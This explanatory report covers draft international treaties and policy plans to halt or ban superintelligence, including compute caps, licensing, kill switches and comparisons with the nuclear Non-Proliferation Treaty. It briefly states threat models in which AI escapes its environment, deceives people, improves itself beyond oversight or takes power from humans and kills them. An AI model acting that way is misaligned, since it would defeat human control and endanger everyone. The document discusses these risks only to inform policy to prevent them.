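# Draft International Treaties to Halt or Prohibit Superintelligence

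## What these treaties would limit, and how the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works

Draft treaties on superintelligence would commit states not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would impose a halt, which is a binding stop to the development of more capable general AI, either permanently, for a set number of years, or until certain conditions are met. Private organisations have been writing such proposals since 2023, but no government has adopted one as a negotiating text. Most of the drafts limit the amount of computation that may go into an AI. Several also draw on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most of the world's states committed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

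### Why some researchers want a halt

The main worry is loss of control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how an automated process sets a modern AI's hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights. They say no one can read these weights well enough to explain why the system made a given choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They fear that a system far beyond human ability, with goals its makers did not choose, would permanently take power from people and plausibly kill them, on purpose or as a side effect. They also worry about misuse, such as large cyberattacks and new biological weapons.

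Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A company or state that fears the outcome of this race therefore gains little by stopping on its own, so Scher and colleagues want an agreement that covers every country.

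Many people in the field do not accept that the danger these treaties are meant to prevent is real or serious enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) supports a treaty but acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could come. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite as support, 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, but most did not. Others share the fear but would rather license developers, strengthen society's defences first, or have one country race ahead while it slows its rivals. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* allows that extraordinary political effort may be possible once AI starts to transform the world,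 but it identifies the hard questions as whether restraint between countries is feasible and whether it is desirable at all.

### Training, inference and FLOP

The weights that Scher and colleagues describe are a model's parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The computer processes data, measures the model's errors and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this many times. Pre-training comes first and draws general patterns out of huge datasets. Post-training then adapts the resulting model, for instance so that it follows instructions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which covers both stages. It also counts all training on a model that existed before the treaty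 took effect as post-training, which has a lower limit. Without that clause, a developer could take the largest model from before the treaty and continue training it under the higher limit.

Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using today's models, whereas *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes global limits on computation for both training and inference.

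The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. These texts use the Nvidia H100, an AI chip, as a yardstick for computing speed (hence "H100-equivalent"). It performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a figure that appears in several drafts. A thousand would need about twelve days, or twice that if they did useful work half the time, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

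The draft treaties also differ in how they count operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations, while the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. The same run can therefore count as twice as large under one text as under the other.

### Why drafters count computation

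The treaty texts also ban superintelligence by name. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines it more narrowly, as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Neither definition helps an inspector much, because nobody can look at a planned training run and reliably predict what the model will be able to do. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, makes the same point in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The *If Anyone Builds It* draft therefore requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence.

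The obvious alternative is to test models once they exist. Scholefield and colleagues review such tests and find them immature. Small changes in prompt wording can shift the results significantly, no one can foresee every harmful use, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Their own treaty still relies on audits. Scher and colleagues also object to the timing. Once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to police inference too, which requires far more intrusive controls.

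Chips are easier to police. AI chips are specialised processors, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The supply chain also depends on few firms. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, call computation "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that a government can find it, deny it to someone and count it. Chips have roughly the same role here as enriched uranium has in nuclear control.

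A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or to obtain a licence. If the rule is an outright ban on training, the threshold is called a compute cap. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used compute thresholds before most of the draft treaties did. The Act uses one to single out the largest general-purpose models, and the order used them to impose reporting duties.

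A threshold on training computation indicates danger only if models trained with more computation are more capable. So far they have tended to be, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, though the computer scientist Sara Hooker and others stress that these are observations about past models, not laws of physics. The alternative measures also have problems. The number of parameters rises with training computation and is harder to monitor, data quality has no standard measure, and a threshold based on expected abilities would require predicting them, which nobody can do. Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds an "initial filter".

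Limits on computation are complicated by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers train a model of given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation required falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take a ninth of that after two years and 1/243 after five. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. If the trend continued long enough, home computers would suffice, and inspectors would learn little from counting chips in data centres. In response, drafters propose letting some body lower the thresholds over time, and MIRI proposes restricting the research itself.

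### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states had ratified it. It now has 191 parties. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website, has eleven short articles. Almost everything in them depends on whether a state is a nuclear-weapon state, defined as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

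Articles I and II contain the central pledges. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. Neither article requires the five to give up the weapons they have.

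Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards, the declarations, inspections and monitoring the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to conclude such an agreement, though each has voluntarily concluded one. The article also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. It sets a timetable for concluding the agreements but leaves the details of inspections to the IAEA and each state.

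The IAEA is a separate, older body and is not a party to the NPT. Its Statute entered into force in 1957 and it concluded its first safeguards agreement in 1959, according to Suseanu's *The NPT and IAEA safeguards*, so the drafters of the NPT could assign verification to an existing inspectorate. AI has no equivalent, and the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have to create one. According to the IAEA, its governing organs are the General Conference, where all member states meet once a year in Vienna, and the Board of Governors, which normally meets five times a year. The NPT's articles set no penalties, so breaches go to the Board and then to the United Nations. In February 2003, the Board reported North Korea, which had just announced its withdrawal from the treaty, to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, according to the summary *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation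 of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

For its first two decades under the NPT, the agency mostly verified what states had declared. Suseanu writes that Iraq and North Korea exposed in the early 1990s how limited its ability was to find undeclared material and activities. The Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol that strengthens the search for them, but each state has to bring its own protocol into force, and only 138 parties had done so by about 2020. The basic agreements are much more widespread, and by the IAEA's count were in force in 182 of the 186 non-nuclear-weapon states by May 2023. The search for undeclared sites is the most relevant part of this history for AI, since a treaty that relies on counting chips would do little good if a state could hide some.

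In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state complies with Articles I and II. It also commits every party to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. This right is in tension with the prohibition on weapons, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article V, on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, reflects hopes from the 1960s, and Article VII preserves the right of states to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons.

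Article VI contains a weakly worded promise about disarmament. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or number of warheads. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

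Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board, so any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block it. Parties also meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 ended without agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to deadlock over Iran. A failed review has no legal effect on the treaty, though experts cited by Geo News think it erodes the treaty's legitimacy.

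Article X lets a state leave the treaty if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. The same article called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and on 11 May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely.

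The commentary in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft repeats the common view that the NPT has kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea, a former party, acquired them too. That might be a fair record for nuclear weapons, but the commentary treats a single ASI built outside its proposed treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, four exceptions to an ASI treaty would be a disaster.

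### Treaty texts, blueprints and frameworks

Some of the AI proposals are much more finished than others. A full treaty text has numbered articles that a state could in principle sign, with definitions, obligations and, usually, terms for leaving. Miotti's paper contains one, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another, and Scher and colleagues include one in an appendix. Readers can judge such a text by its exact wording, though its writers may not want it read that strictly. Those behind the *If Anyone Builds It* draft say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

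A blueprint describes a treaty's rules and institutions in ordinary prose and leaves lawyers to draft the clauses. *A Narrow Path* is the main example. A framework only recommends a treaty with certain elements, as Scholefield and colleagues do after reviewing other people's proposals. (A "framework convention", by contrast, is a binding treaty that states general principles and leaves the details to later agreements.) If a blueprint or framework omits something, the writers may simply not have addressed it yet.

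In order of date, with the national bills of 2026 at the end:

- 2023: *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a blueprint by Tolga Bilge.
- November 2023: *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, Miotti's full text for a compute cap.
- 2024: *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's blueprint, whose opening measures aim to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.
- 2024 and March 2025: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the framework by Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory.
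- 5 March 2025: *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's essay, a framework with limits on training and inference.
- 2025, to accompany the book: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a full text.
- November 2025: the agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a full text with a paper that explains it.
- 8 September 2026: Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on American and British bills to ban superintelligence.
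- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose an American ban and would make it US policy to seek international agreements to the same end.

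## The 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published their *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* in November 2023, the month of the British government's first AI Safety Summit. Miotti was then at the AI company Conjecture, and later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* for ControlAI. The draft has fourteen articles and a preamble that borrows from the NPT's, and Miotti and Wasil offered it to governments as a template. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper, argues for the policy. When Wasil posted the draft on an online forum, one reader raised four objections, most of which are valid given the draft's wording.

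### Two thresholds and a ban by name

Article II sets two compute thresholds. The Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, is the compute cap. States must prohibit both civilians and the military from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above it. The Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. States can regulate systems below the Danger Threshold as they please.

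Miotti's companion paper proposes stricter rules for the middle tier than the treaty does. Companies would have to give regulators positive evidence that a system is safe before building it, such as evidence that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative or that breaking through its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence. The treaty lets each state decide what is "appropriate", so a lenient government could approve almost anything under 10^24.

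The treaty forbids possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them, and has no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would have required companies to shut down and delete their largest models. This is stricter than the companion paper suggests. There, Miotti writes of stopping the *development* of large systems and says that the leading models of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks.

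Article II also bans certain kinds of AI regardless of size, including human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the treaty treats as the same thing), superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems. The definition of AGI is the weak point. Article I describes it as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and is not confined to a narrow field. Miotti says that the systems of 2023 already performed at or above human level on a variety of intellectual tasks, and notes that GPT-4 scored better than 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and 88% on the law school admission test. A government could use this evidence to argue that OpenAI had already built a prohibited system. Another could argue that GPT-4 fell far short of AGI, and the treaty gives no test for deciding which is right.

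The numerical limits have loopholes too. Article II bases them on the compute "required to develop" a system, which might mean either what the developer used or the least that would have sufficed. Better methods keep lowering that minimum, so a developer that exceeded the cap could claim that a more efficient run would have stayed under it. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but gives no rate for converting the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so on the strictest reading a 16-bit run would count as zero. It also has no rule on whether later training of the same model adds to its total. Negotiators could easily fix these gaps, but a determined company could exploit the current text.

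### Why 10^24, and which models it would have caught

Miotti gives several reasons for setting the cap at 10^24 FLOP. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Existing systems already did well on hard exams. Some industry leaders expected AGI soon. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought human-level systems could come within two or three years. Most AI work needed far less computation than 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would not affect it.

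These are reasons to act quickly, and they would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. Moravec compared the speeds of brains and computers, which do not translate directly into the total computation of a training run. The paper also warns that a threshold set "too low" would let someone develop AGI outside international control, but a lower cap forbids more, so this is presumably a slip. The most informative justification is a short remark that 10^24 is "around the size of ChatGPT". In effect, the draft proposed stopping near the level of the best-known AI product of the day, and the figure makes more sense as a political line than as an estimate of where danger begins.

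Developers rarely publish their training totals, so any list of models above the cap rests partly on estimates. OpenAI has not released a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates of around 2 × 10^25 would put it at about twenty times the cap. Llama 2, released in July 2023, is easier to check because Meta reported its size and training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on, then by six. For the largest version, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23, just under the cap. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, comes to 8.4 × 10^22. That is 84 times the Danger Threshold, so everyone who ran the small model on their own computer would have had to show compliance with safeguards.

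The cap was also low compared with the thresholds governments adopted. Scholefield and colleagues give the threshold in the EU's AI Act as 10^25 FLOP and the one in President Biden's order as 10^26. Miotti and Wasil's cap would have banned some training runs too small to require reporting under either.

### Who can change the figures

The drafters knew that the 10^24 figure would go out of date. Article III calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and states that dangerous AI is expected to need less computation over time. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and under Article X they would also review the Danger Threshold.

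The treaty has no voting rule for these review conferences and no procedure for amendments, so it is unclear whether a majority could lower the cap or whether one objection would block it. The international agency described in Article VI has the clearest power to adjust the figures, but it would not exist when the treaty took effect. The agency could also lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until states created it, they might be stuck with the 2023 figures while algorithms improved, which Article III was supposed to prevent.

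### Emergency plans, hotlines and the arms race

Article IV requires every state to develop and regularly test a plan for stopping dangerous AI quickly. The plan must enable officials to halt a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap, and to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off the API through which outside software uses it.

Miotti describes what this "kill switch" would involve. Officials would monitor the largest projects, keep direct lines to developers and cloud providers, and hold drills every few months. In one drill, they would pretend that a new prompting trick lets ChatGPT users launch dangerous cyberattacks, then have OpenAI take the service down for a few minutes. This seems one of the more practical parts of the scheme, since a single government could start now without a treaty. But it works best on models that a company runs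 on its own servers, because officials cannot recall copies of models that people have downloaded, such as Meta's Llama 2. A training run could also finish before officials learned of it. At full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10^24 16-bit operations in about three hours, so a government that found out the next morning would be too late to stop the run.

Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers, who would have to report dangerous capabilities and suspected breaches. States must also give "appropriate protections" to whistleblowers. The treaty defines a whistleblower as someone who reports wrongdoing to the state where it happens or to a trusted international agency. If that state is running a secret project, the agency is the only alternative, but the treaty does not create one. An engineer who told a foreign government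 instead would have no claim to protection.

Article VII commits states to work in good faith on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world. The forum reader worried that this would put some countries off. It might, but it shouldn't, because the article specifies no payment, technology transfer or deadline. Poorer countries might reasonably complain that it offers them too little.

The reader also asked what Article IX "might actually entail". It commits states to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race and preventing future ones. The treaty does not define an arms race or specify what the negotiations should produce, so the question remains open. Article IX could still add something to Article II, which already bans the systems that states would race to build, because the treaty does not limit how many AI chips a state may own. A government could obey every article while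 amassing enough chips for a breakout, a rush to build a banned system before others can stop it. Any limit on such stockpiles would have to come from the Article IX talks.

### What is left of verification and enforcement

The treaty is weakest on checking compliance. Article V requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". The reader pointed out that nobody had defined "large concentrations", the most damaging of the four comments. Article I defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. One H100 could do 10^21 16-bit operations in about twelve days, so a single chip would seem to qualify. The reporting duty then depends entirely on the word "large". One state could report every room with a hundred chips while another reported only its biggest data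 centres, and both could claim to comply.

Article V also calls for a system that can verify the use of declared hardware and detect secret facilities, but it does not assign this work to anyone. States undertake only to negotiate a protocol for visits by independent evaluators and, under Article VI, an agency that would verify compliance. Neither negotiation has a deadline, and each state would police itself in the meantime.

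The draft also contains no penalties. States would have to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and the other three permanent members can veto any measure. Parties would settle disagreements about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a party unhappy with the outcome could leave on six months' notice. Miotti proposes chip export controls, backed by sanctions, on states that stay out, but the treaty text includes neither.

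The plan was for one major country, such as the United States or Britain, to first impose a cap at home and build a kill switch. It would then present the treaty at a second summit six months after the British one, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. By the time the treaty was presented, that country would have shown that enforcement could work. No government took that first step, and without it the treaty's thin provisions on inspection have little support.

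### MAGIC, the body that would be exempt

The agency in Article VI would also study highly powerful AI to learn how to control it. Miotti had already co-written a much fuller proposal for such a body with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Under that proposal, the consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above 10^24 FLOP and closely oversee smaller runs above a lower threshold, much as under the treaty.

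The consortium would start with models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand how they work and set firm limits on them. It would build something more capable only after proving the current generation safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its early products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and all members would share the results. For countries that would otherwise fall behind in the technology race, Hausenloy and colleagues see a say in how AI develops as the main reason to join and the shared results as a further incentive.

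Security would resemble that of a weapons laboratory. Computers would be disconnected from the internet, staff would undergo background checks and could be imprisoned for leaks, and the site would be somewhere neutral, perhaps Singapore. As evidence that large projects can keep secrets, the paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies were passing on details of the bomb's design at the time.

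Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also concede that there is little evidence so far that safer designs can be made to work. This weakens their comparison with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent the safe replacement for today's AI.

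They expect domestic enforcement to be fairly easy, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. They quote the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. Cloud records would provide little information, however, about armies or companies that train in their own data centres. For the longer term, they propose a directory of chips and tighter control over chip supply chains. They expressly do not cover the rules needed to enforce the ban, or whether their proposals are politically feasible. The treaty leaves enforcement to an agency that states have yet to negotiate, so neither paper sets out rules for inspections.

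In *Taking control*, Miotti combines the compute cap with MAGIC, an international laboratory that would set and update both thresholds and be the only body exempt from the cap. The draft treaty contains no such exemption. Article II requires each state to prohibit all development above the cap on its territory, including by an international laboratory, so MAGIC could not legally train the systems it is meant to study under Article VI. The parties would have to change the treaty before MAGIC could open.

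The forum reader noticed the omission and hoped it would stay. The reader argued that a cap is needed because nobody, whether OpenAI or an international body, knows how to build AGI safely. If exceeding the cap were safe, governments would want to do it for their own projects, and if it were dangerous, MAGIC should not do it either. The reader also argued that people can accept a cap that applies to everyone but will resent one that exempts a privileged group.

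The political point is stronger than the safety point, which is based only on the size of a run, although the danger also depends on who conducts it. A laboratory with no competitors could take years over each step and abandon a model that behaved strangely, which a company in a race would struggle to do. But that only helps if the researchers can recognise a dangerous model in time, and Miotti argues against voluntary company policies on the grounds that current tests cannot do this reliably.

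### Bilge's treaty and an absolute ceiling

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a blueprint from the same year, handles the exemption differently. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10^25. The treaty would also create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for similar measures, including a joint safety laboratory, compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, and a commission to monitor compliance. It also asks for public access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, so that countries have less reason to race.

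Bilge's plan would restrict companies more than Miotti's. The largest Llama 2 would have fallen under Miotti's cap but exceeded Bilge's limit about eightfold. Even GPT-3, from 2020, would have exceeded Bilge's limit, at roughly 3 × 10^23 by the same rule of thumb. The joint laboratory would have a separate limit of 25 times Miotti's cap, slightly above the common estimate for GPT-4.

That ceiling partly answers the forum reader's objection, because at least one limit applies to everyone. It would still leave a privileged group below the limit, and unless someone kept lowering it, a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models as methods improved. MAGIC has no ceiling, so its researchers could continue for as long as they could prove each step safe. Miotti and Bilge reached different answers in 2023, and a year later they co-authored *A Narrow Path*.

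## A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan for a 20-year halt

Miotti's 2023 treaty relied mainly on its compute cap and left inspection and enforcement to later talks. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI released in October 2024, is a much broader plan. It assumes that AI could drive humanity extinct and seeks to identify what would prevent this for at least 20 years and leave the world stable afterwards. It calls for countries to coordinate the response, arguing that it would be dangerous for one power to impose it on the rest.

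The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions so that these controls survive rivalry between governments and rogue projects by states or private groups. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would use the time to develop the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control.

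*A Narrow Path* claims that Phase 0, "with correct execution", should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Almost any ban would last that long if everyone carried it out correctly, so the plan's success depends on how it would deal with people who don't.

The plan takes the danger as a premise and so does little to prove it. When ControlAI posted the summary on an online forum, one reader checked four factual claims from the introduction and found adequate support for two. The source for the claim that AI can rival humanity was a 2023 magazine article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates that the reader could not trace. The reader thought both claims were probably true, and that the plan was about as careful as other writing in AI policy debates. The weak sourcing does not affect the design of the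 halt, but a government that isn't already worried would want better evidence before closing part of an industry.

### The four bans

Phase 0 bans superintelligence and three kinds of AI that could lead to it or escape control. The bans cover models of any size, including those too small to need a licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief that urges governments to set up national regulators, summarizes the four bans. The brief is part of a campaign that, according to ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, applies the principles of the 2024 plan.

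"No Superintelligent AIs" forbids systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. The brief does not specify which humans or which tasks, and it mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming any. A regulator that compared AI with the average adult might have to ban products already on sale, while one that compared it with the best expert in every field could wait until very late to act.

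The "No AIs Improving AIs" ban caused the most argument on the forum. It is meant to keep AI from taking over AI research and improving itself faster than people could follow. One reader thought it addressed few dangers that the other three bans missed, and expected it to be too unpopular to pass or, if softened, too weak to matter. The reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three bans.

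ControlAI replied that the ban applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A spreadsheet or an operating system would not count, even if AI researchers used it every day. ControlAI argued that this limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activity. The reader answered that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system, because training finds its weights by optimisation.

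The definition exempts ordinary software but almost nothing that people now call AI. The brief is, if anything, broader. It says AI systems should not improve or develop others, "particularly those not directly written by humans", and "particularly" implies that the rule also covers other systems. Developers routinely use large models to write training data for smaller ones, grade their answers and help with the code. A strict regulator would end all of that. A lenient one might allow a chatbot to propose changes if an engineer approves them, and a company could then automate most of its research, with the engineer's approval as a formality.

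The claim that the ban on AI improving AI adds little is less convincing. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that controls on large data centres do not easily stop better algorithms, and this ban is the only one of the four that deals with that directly. It would be a partial remedy, because the brief's bans would not stop human researchers from finding better methods.

"No Environmental Breakout" would prohibit AI that is able to escape its designated environment, even if it has never done so. The regulator could also forbid access to outside systems and networks that the developer has authorised, if it considers the access unsafe. An AI assistant that browses the web and runs programs with its user's permission could therefore be illegal. This power makes sense because owners can be careless about permissions. Compliance is hard to prove, since a more capable system might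 find a way out that testers missed.

"No Unbounded AIs" forbids anyone to develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which the brief describes as a robust argument that the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the operator has to make the argument and the regulator can reject it. This may be the strictest of the four bans. Miotti admitted in 2023 that experts could not yet provide such evidence. If they still can't, no honest developer could train a large general model, and this ban would bring about the halt almost by itself. If the regulator accepted weaker arguments, development would continue under supervision. The strictness of Phase 0 probably depends more on which arguments the regulator would accept than on any compute threshold.

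### Three licences

The brief proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which mostly study and test models, into independent regulators. They would issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on who the customers are |
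| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | No figure | Approval, which is automatic if the model gains no significant new capabilities |

None of these is a compute cap, since a developer with a good enough application could get permission for a run of any size. The training threshold is ten times higher than Miotti's cap. It equals the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but the Act lets companies go ahead subject to certain duties, while ControlAI would make them get permission first. The required plans would match the voluntary commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which would become legal conditions of the licence. The American version of ControlAI's brief keeps the 10^25 figure but cites existing industrial security and safety boards as its inspiration.

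The compute threshold of 10^17 operations a second is low enough that many universities and medium-sized companies would need a licence. About 100 H100 chips reach it, and they would cost around $3 million at 2025 prices. The low limit serves a purpose, because a data centre just below it would need more than three years at full speed to complete a 10^25-operation training run. In practice, anyone who wanted to train a model of that size would have to use a licensed site or combine several unlicensed ones.

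The same unlicensed data centre could, however, complete a smaller run of 10^24 in about four months at full speed, or eight months at half speed. Under the brief's figures, a company could therefore reach Miotti's cap without a training licence or a compute licence. This gap would grow with time, because at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, a 10^24 run would in a little over two years produce a model as capable as a 10^25 run does at the start.

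Regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds to prevent this. The brief gives the job to a new AI Safety Board, which would define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence, with advice from a Scientific Advisory Group. The brief includes no timetable or formula for lowering them. A board can act much faster than states can amend a treaty, especially if an unexpected discovery makes small models more capable. But it can also do nothing, or raise the thresholds when a large company complains. A rule that lowered them automatically each year, unless the Board voted otherwise, would make inaction safer.

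### One training run under the scheme

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4. It plans to rent 5,000 H100s from a cloud provider. If the chips do useful work half the time, the run will take about 20 weeks.

The provider's data centre is about fifty times over the compute threshold, so it must already have a licence. The provider has to track its chips and know who is renting them, so the regulator could learn about the project from the provider even if the company kept quiet.

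Before training starts, the company applies for a training licence, explaining how it will limit the risks and how it would shut the model down if they became unacceptable. It also needs a safety case, or it will breach the ban on unbounded AI. The application might well fail on the safety case. The company can describe its tests and security measures, but if the regulator demands a robust argument that a model which does not yet exist will never use a dangerous capability, the company may be unable to provide one.

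Suppose the regulator accepts the argument and the training run begins. After ten weeks, engineers notice that the half-trained model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. The company should stop under its own plan. If it carries on, the AI Safety Board can order it to shut the model down. If it has broken one of the four bans, the regulator can also revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The regulator can act only if someone reports the problem or its own monitoring detects it.

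Suppose instead that the run goes smoothly and the company releases the model. A software firm uses it to summarise hospital notes and gets an application licence automatically. Another firm trains the model further until it is much better at programming, so it needs a proper review. This third licence covers upgrades that a threshold on the original training run would miss, because post-training can add a lot of ability with little computation. But the brief does not explain who decides whether an upgrade is "significant". If applicants decide, some will surely conclude that their own upgrades are minor.

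### Who would use the kill switch

Phase 0 also requires cloud providers to be able to shut models down. A forum reader pointed out that companies might hesitate to use this kill switch because doing so would be costly and painful for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The threat of lawsuits could then make the regulator hesitate instead. A fixed compensation scheme might work better, since nobody would have to prove in court that a shutdown had been a mistake.

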